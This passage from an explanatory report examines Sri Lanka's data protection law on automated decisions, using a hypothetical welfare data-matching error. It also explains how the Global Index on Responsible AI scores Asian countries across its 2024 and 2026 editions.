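The authority also needs staff. *PDPA enforcement to begin within a year from Jan. 2027* (Fernando, 2026) reported in May that the authority had recruited a director general and was still hiring at lower levels. Waruna Sri Dhanapala, secretary to the digital economy ministry, told Fernando that the government planned to make the act operational within a year from January 2027. Most of the act had been due to start in March 2025, but the 2025 amendment removed the fixed time limits, so the government's new timeline is not a legal deadline. The Supreme Court declined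 to let a challenge to the delay proceed because the amendment had regularised the delay, but it told the government to take prompt steps.

Some protection will begin in January, when the provisions that the Authority describes as the core compliance framework take effect, according to Daily FT's *Data protection compliance regime takes effect on 1 Jan. 2027* (2026). Under Part I, controllers must tell people about automated decisions of the kind section 18 covers, give them "reasonably meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain how to use the rights in Part II. Unless the government acts before January, agencies will have to describe a right to review that people cannot yet use.

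Section 24, in Part III, requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it begins any systematic and extensive evaluation of personal data, including profiling, and a new one if it changes its methods or technology. The original act required the organisation to send each assessment to the Authority, but since the amendment it must do so only when the Authority asks in writing. The section does not require publication, so Chandana's audit summaries would give the public information that the assessments do not.

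### A household loses its benefit

Suppose a Sri Lankan welfare agency compares its list of recipients with the vehicle register. The software treats two men with similar names as one person, wrongly records a poor household as owning a car, and stops its monthly payment. The household is invented, but governments do use such systems. Amnesty International studied the use of data matching for welfare in the Indian state of Telangana in 2024. The table applies Chandana's proposals and two rights from the act to the invented household, although he does not discuss such a case in the interview.

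| Safeguard | What the household could learn | What it could repair |
|---|---|---|
| AI use register | The agency checks recipients against vehicle records | Nothing directly |
| Explanation | The agency thinks the household owns a particular car | Nothing directly, but the household knows what to disprove |
| Appeal | Whether the agency accepts the household's evidence | The payment, if the reviewer has power to restore it |
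| Audit summary | How often the software confuses people | The system, if the agency acts on the findings |
| Right to information request | How the agency tested the software, if it releases the records | Nothing directly |
| Correction of data, section 15 | Whether the agency accepts that its data are wrong | The false match |
| Review, section 18 | The reasons, if the agency refuses a review | Possibly the payment |

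The explanation would help this household most at the start. If the agency tells the family only that it is "ineligible", the family may send proof of income when the real problem is a car. The notice required from January might not solve this, because it describes a system's general logic and does not have to name the fact that decided a particular case.

The household probably would not read a register before losing its payment. But a charity that saw several similar cases could use the register to connect them, then compare their number with the error rate in an audit summary.

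An appeal could restore the money, but if the agency takes the full three months the act allows for a reply, the household could miss three payments before it hears anything. The agency could avoid this by giving notice first and continuing to pay while it checks. That would cost money when the flag was correct, but the agency could recover some of it later, while repaying a family later would not undo the meals it missed. Chandana calls for "accessible grievance mechanisms" but does not say whether payments should continue during an appeal.

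Under section 18, the household would have to show that its loss was irreversible as well as continuous, and overcome the exception for decisions authorised by written law. Section 15's right to correct inaccurate data has neither condition, and it applies whether or not a computer made the decision alone. The vehicle register correctly lists the car as the other man's, so the household would need to challenge the agency's match. Correcting that match would remove the reason for stopping the payment but would not by itself oblige the agency to resume it.

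Section 15 is also in Part II and has no starting date. The agency's duty to keep data accurate is in Part I, so from January the agency will have to take reasonable steps to correct such a mistake, even though the household cannot yet use its right to demand a correction.

### When an official approves the output

Now suppose that the software sends 500 flags to an official, who approves them all in an afternoon without opening any files. Nothing has changed for the household. But on a literal reading of the act, the decision is no longer "solely" automated because a person took part, so the household would lose the right to a review under section 18.

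Read literally, the definition might exclude even more. The Parliament of Sri Lanka defined "processing" to include collecting and storing data, so an agency could argue that a clerk who typed in the application had made the processing partly manual. A court might reject this as absurd, and the act's definitions apply only "unless the context otherwise requires". It could also hold that an official who never looks at the evidence takes no real part in the decision. But the phrase "any manual processing" would make either ruling harder to justify.

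This also creates a conflict with the draft AI strategy, which calls for human involvement in decisions where necessary. That involvement is meant to protect people, but an agency could follow the advice and escape section 18 by adding only a quick approval. Chandana's own proposal avoids the problem because he wants an explanation whenever AI "influences" a decision, but the right he relies on in the data protection act is narrower.

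Parliament could fix this by removing "solely" or changing the definition. Until then, the Authority could issue guidelines on what counts as a genuine human decision. An official might need access to the underlying records, enough time to read them and the power to reject the software's answer. The agency could also publish how often its officials disagree with the software. If officials approved all 500 flags and appeals later overturned 50, the public would have good reason to doubt that anyone was checking. Guidelines could improve how agencies behave but could not extend section 18 beyond what the act allows.

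### Guidance or a duty to disclose

The draft strategy proposes mandatory disclosure in critical domains, which would bind agencies that could ignore voluntary guidance. The requirement could also cover decisions that an official nominally approves. The notice duty that begins in January may not cover those decisions, because it refers to decisions under section 18.

Sri Lanka could make disclosure compulsory by statute and leave its form and content to guidance, because the right explanation for a refused benefit differs from the right one for a medical referral. Officials and sector experts could write the guidance and revise it as complaints come in, which is close to how Chandana would use soft law.

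A quicker step would be to bring Part II of the existing act into force. Since the 2025 amendment, the minister can do this by publishing an order in the Gazette, without returning to Parliament. The practical obstacle is the regulator's readiness, because it would soon have to hear appeals from people using their new rights.

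## How do Asian countries compare on responsible AI?

Sri Lanka scored 10.92 out of 100 in the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, below India's 38.51 and the average of 19.80 for Asia and Oceania. The Index compares what countries do to keep AI consistent with human rights and ethical principles. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, published the first edition in 2024 and the second in July 2026. Chandana led a team that checked data for the first edition, and he later co-wrote a draft report on responsible AI in Asia.

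### How the first edition calculated a score

For the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), a researcher in each of 138 countries answered 1,862 questions about what happened there between November 2021 and November 2023. There were 98 questions on each of 19 themes, including data protection, gender equality, public procurement and access to remedies. The themes fall into three dimensions: human rights and AI, responsible AI governance, and responsible AI capacities, such as the skills of public officials.

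For each theme, the researchers looked for three types of evidence, which the Index calls pillars. Government frameworks are national laws, policies, strategies and guidelines. Government actions are steps to develop or carry out those frameworks, along with other government projects on the theme. The third pillar is the work of non-state actors, meaning universities, civil society groups and companies.

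The Index team put the evidence for each pillar on a scale from 0 to 100 and then adjusted it with a coefficient for the country. They built the coefficients from World Bank and Freedom House data on the rule of law, the quality of regulation, government effectiveness, corruption, free expression and the freedom to organise. According to Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy (2025), in *Strengthening AI governance*, no coefficient could fall below 0.25, so every country kept at least a quarter of its original score. They give the weights as 40 percent for frameworks, 40 percent for actions and 20 percent for non-state actors. The calculation is therefore:

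Index score = 0.4 × c₁F + 0.4 × c₂A + 0.2 × c₃N

F, A and N are the evidence scores for the three pillars, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the coefficients. The table applies the formula to two invented countries with identical evidence. Country A has strong institutions, while Country B has weak courts and an ineffective government but a fairly free civil society.

| Pillar | Evidence score | Country A: coefficient | Country A: adjusted score | Country B: coefficient | Country B: adjusted score |
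|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government frameworks | 50 | 0.9 | 45 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Government actions | 30 | 0.9 | 27 | 0.4 | 12 |
| Non-state actors | 40 | 0.9 | 36 | 0.8 | 32 |
| Index score | 40 | | 36 | | 21.2 |

Country B loses almost half its points because of the general condition of its institutions. If all its coefficients were at the minimum, it would score 10.

Georgia's results illustrate the weighting. *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results* (2024), by IDFI, a Georgian institute that worked on the Index, gives the country's pillar scores as 28.30, 7.93 and 16.69. Applying the weights gives Georgia's total of 11.32 + 3.17 + 3.34 = 17.83.

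Sri Lanka scored 15.79 for non-state actors, according to the Daily Mirror's *Sri Lanka in 72nd spot in Global Index on Responsible AI*. By the same arithmetic, this contributed about 3.2 points to its total. The two government pillars must have supplied the other 7.8, so they averaged about 9.7 out of 100. It is unclear from the total how much of that low average came from a shortage of AI policies and how much from the coefficients. A Sri Lankan official would need to know, because a new AI policy would fix only the shortage.

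### Chandana's part in the Index

LIRNEasia was one of two Asian hubs for the first edition of the index and supervised the researchers in 15 countries. According to LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), its staff checked each questionnaire against a set of guidelines and approved or rejected it. Approved questionnaires went to outside reviewers, and LIRNEasia then worked with the country researchers to answer the reviewers' comments.

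Chandana was the regional lead, according to his LIRNEasia profile. The role involved training, support and quality control. Adams and colleagues made the judgments in the global report, and they thank him as a contributor.

Chandana compares Asian countries in LIRNEasia's *Responsible AI in Asia* (2025), written with his colleague Sukitha Bandaranayake. The report begins with Asia's position in the Index and the main regional patterns. Part II uses national case studies to examine good practice and gaps in governance, and the last part identifies developments likely to shape AI governance in the region. Ana Florido, a co-author of the global report, helped write Part II. Anushka Jain and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, wrote the India case study, so its judgments are theirs.

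The institute posted the full draft in March 2025 and took comments until 13 April. LIRNEasia had planned to release the report that month, but the published version is a draft. Several of its authors also worked on the Index, so they know how researchers gathered the evidence, but the report is not an outside check on that evidence.

### How Asian countries scored

| Country or region | Score, first edition | World rank |
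|---|---|---|
| India | 38.51 | – |
| Philippines | 35.46 | 31 |
| Asia and Oceania average | 19.80 | – |
| Pakistan | 13.19 | – |
| Sri Lanka | 10.92 | 72 |

The Philippine and regional figures come from BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 31st in AI responsibility index*. India scored about the same as the European average, which Kumar and colleagues put at 38.94. The average for Africa was 5.83.

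Sri Lanka's result looks better by rank than by score. It ranked near the middle in the world's largest survey of responsible AI with about 11 points, because nearly half the countries scored even less. Scores at that level were also close together. Georgia ranked 12 places higher with only seven more points, so a small amount of new evidence could move a country a long way up the list.

International cooperation was the highest-scoring theme in every region. Adams and colleagues explain that most countries earned these points by citing their adoption of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. All 193 member states adopted the recommendation in 2021, and adopting it is weak evidence of what a government does at home.

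Having a national AI strategy did not guarantee a high score. Of the 34 countries that scored between 25 and 50, including India and the Philippines, 79 percent had one. Adams and colleagues judged that these countries were still far from showing they could ensure responsible AI.

The global report highlights several Asian examples, and they vary in how much protection they offer:

- South Korea has ethics guidelines that call for disadvantaged people to have access to AI.
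- Singapore announced a foundation for AI Verify, its testing software, in 2023.
- In India, the Telangana High Court took up an activist's challenge to the unregulated use of facial recognition.
- A bill in the Philippines would let people choose a human alternative to an AI system where suitable.
- In Pakistan, an independent institute published a study of algorithmic bias.

None of these is a binding AI law. A person harmed by an algorithm could use the Indian case only if the court acted, or the Philippine bill only if the legislature did.

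### What the scores can miss

The first edition did not measure whether AI systems in a country met responsible AI standards, or how large technology companies behaved there. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) lists this as the edition's main limitation, because the edition measures stated commitments and policies instead of the AI that governments and companies use. For example, an agency could introduce an AI welfare system that wrongly cut off thousands of families without lowering its country's score.

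The coefficients are meant to account for policies that exist only on paper, but they are crude because they describe a country's institutions in general. A capable data regulator loses points if the country's courts are weak, and an efficient state gets nearly full credit for an AI guideline even if its officials ignore it.

Georgia's result shows that a law can count towards a country's score without mentioning AI. IDFI credits Georgia's data protection law under the theme of remedies because it lets people contest automated decisions. Section 18 of Sri Lanka's data protection law offers a similar right but is not yet in force. If researchers credited both laws equally, the scores would not show whether people can use the right yet, which is what matters most to someone who has lost a benefit.

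Pakistan's small lead over Sri Lanka is also hard to interpret. Sri Lanka passed a data protection act in 2022, while Pakistan still had only a draft bill when LIRNEasia later studied its data laws. Data protection is one of 19 themes, so Pakistan could make up the points on others. But the totals would mislead a reader who wanted to know which country gave personal data more legal protection.

The data are also old, ending before Sri Lanka published its draft strategy and before India set up its national AI programme in March 2024. The Index was planned as an annual publication, but the next edition took two years.

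### The 2026 edition

The Global Center released the second edition of the index in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) covers 135 countries and looks at what they did between November 2023 and October 2025.

The scoring is now very different. It uses 38 indicators, 37 of which fall into five equally weighted dimensions, such as trust and safety or the use of AI in public services. Within each dimension, AI policy counts for 60 percent, civil society engagement for 10 percent, and "enabling conditions", the broader structures that support responsible AI, for 30 percent. Binding rules score higher than non-binding ones, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026).

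The second edition adds points for broader national conditions, whereas the first multiplied a country's points by coefficients. In the first edition, a country with perfect evidence but the lowest possible coefficients would have scored 25. In the second, a country with full marks for policy and civil society but none for enabling conditions would score 70. A country with excellent enabling conditions and no AI policy could now score up to 30, but would have scored close to nothing before. The difference between a country's 2024 and 2026 scores would therefore reflect changes in the formula as well as changes in the country.

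The remaining indicator is a penalty for governments that use AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to human rights or democracy. One documented case reduces a country's score by 4 percent, and four or more reduce it by 10 percent, so a score of 50 would fall to 48 or 45. The penalty partly answers the complaint that the first edition ignored harmful systems, but it is small and does not increase after the fourth case.

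Japan scored highest in Asia on responsible AI, at 55.66, followed by the Kyrgyz Republic at 51.64, South Korea at 47.69, Singapore at 45.21 and China at 43.58. These figures come from the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, which lists only the top five countries in each region. India is not among them, so it scored no higher than China. The average score was about 35 worldwide and 27 in the Global South.

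Countries in the Global South are writing more AI policy, and the average number of Index topics that their frameworks cover rose from 2.5 to 4.7. But the researchers classed 78 percent of the cases they found in these countries as non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North. They found evidence that governments had implemented the frameworks in only 45 percent of Global South cases.

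A country that follows Chandana's advice to begin with guidance will earn fewer points for it than one that passes a binding AI act, although the existing laws he relies on could make up some of the difference. That could matter if governments write policy with the Index in mind. *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)*, published by EWMI, a partner organisation, reports that the first edition informed AI policy in Kenya and Colombia. The scoring rewards countries for rights that people can enforce, but it may also tempt a government to pass a law it cannot implement.

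Only 18 percent of countries require governments to disclose their algorithmic systems, the weakest result of any indicator. His proposed AI use register would address this gap. The researchers also found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 countries.

### Similar policies in South Asia

*AI Governance in South Asia* (Mohanty, 2026), a paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes much the same approach to AI by the governments of India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Bhutan. All five have published national AI strategies, some only as drafts, and none has a separate AI law. They apply existing laws, add guidelines, and concentrate on uses in fields such as farming, health and education. The comparison does not include Pakistan.

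This is close to what Chandana recommends for Sri Lanka. He was one of four experts who commented on a draft of the paper, but its views are Mohanty's.

Mohanty sees convergence, but the Index gives India more than three times Sri Lanka's score. Both can be right, because Mohanty compares the policies that governments have chosen, while the Index counts how many themes they have acted on and adjusts for the strength of their institutions. India has committed far more resources to its policy, including more than 38,000 graphics processors that startups and researchers can use at subsidised rates. Sri Lanka has yet to carry out most of its plans for data and computing.

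India also shows the limits of relying on old laws. In its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, the government acknowledges gaps in the laws on copyright, data protection and the liability of online platforms, and accepts that Parliament may need to amend some laws. The ministry that promotes AI in India also regulates it, which creates the same conflict of interest as Sri Lanka's proposed national centre would. The guidelines appeared just after the period that the second edition of the Index covers, so they cannot have affected India's score.

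Mohanty wants the five countries to cooperate on practical projects. They could share data for narrow purposes such as flood forecasting and disease surveillance, with agreed rules for each type of data. They could also pool text and speech in local languages to train AI models. Smaller countries would gain most from the language project, since few companies will build a model for Dzongkha, Bhutan's national language, at their own expense. Data sharing would be harder because each country would have to trust the others' safeguards, several of which are new or unfinished.

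### Data governance across seven countries

LIRNEasia has studied these safeguards through Harnessing Data for Democratic Development in South and Southeast Asia (D4D Asia), a project that covers India, Indonesia, Nepal, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Thailand, with South Korea as an additional case. In *Untangling Data Governance*, Prakash (2025) describes himself as the project's co-principal investigator. LIRNEasia's account of the project does not name Chandana, and the project's findings should not be credited to him.

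The main regional theme is that using data for development and growth is in tension with protecting privacy and other human rights. LIRNEasia's *Data Governance* describes how researchers traced this tension in all seven countries. In Indonesia, for example, the project brought officials and companies together to discuss how personal data could flow to the United States without weakening the country's data protection law.

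The country studies found similar weaknesses. LIRNEasia's *Harnessing Data for Democratic Development in South and Southeast Asia* (2025), the Sri Lankan report, examines laws that open up data as well as laws that restrict it. It found that limited institutional capacity, conflicting regulations and poor implementation hindered a coherent system. The Pakistani study also found too little capacity and fragmented rules. These findings support Chandana's worry about overloading regulators but weaken his case for relying on existing data laws.

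A separate 2024 report, *Beyond the Hype*, examines how data protection laws in South and Southeast Asia deal with the risks of AI. LIRNEasia's *Responsible AI Archives* describes it as a study of existing laws, the starting point Chandana favours. Data protection law can address only some of those risks. It can help a person whose record is wrong, but it helps less when an unfair rule is applied to accurate data.

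### The Asia AI4D Observatory

LIRNEasia, the East-West Management Institute, JustJobs Network and EngageMedia launched the Asia AI4D Observatory in February 2026 to collect evidence on responsible AI across South and Southeast Asia. The three-year programme will compare countries' progress, build a public collection of responsible AI projects, and advise governments (LIRNEasia, 2026).

The researchers plan to map six things that AI development depends on: data, computing power, algorithms, skills and labour, investment, and policy. They also plan to develop a way of evaluating individual AI projects, which could supply what the Index lacks. An AI system in a hospital could be harmful in a country with excellent guidelines or well run in a country with few, so finding out requires studying the system itself.

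By July 2026 the team had begun mapping studies and a review of existing AI indices. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the British foreign ministry fund the observatory. IDRC also paid for D4D Asia and, with other donors, for both editions of the Index. IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* confirms this for the first edition. LIRNEasia and the East-West Management Institute also worked on the Index. Those ties give the observatory experienced staff and ready contacts, but they also mean it can't provide an independent test of the Index's methods.
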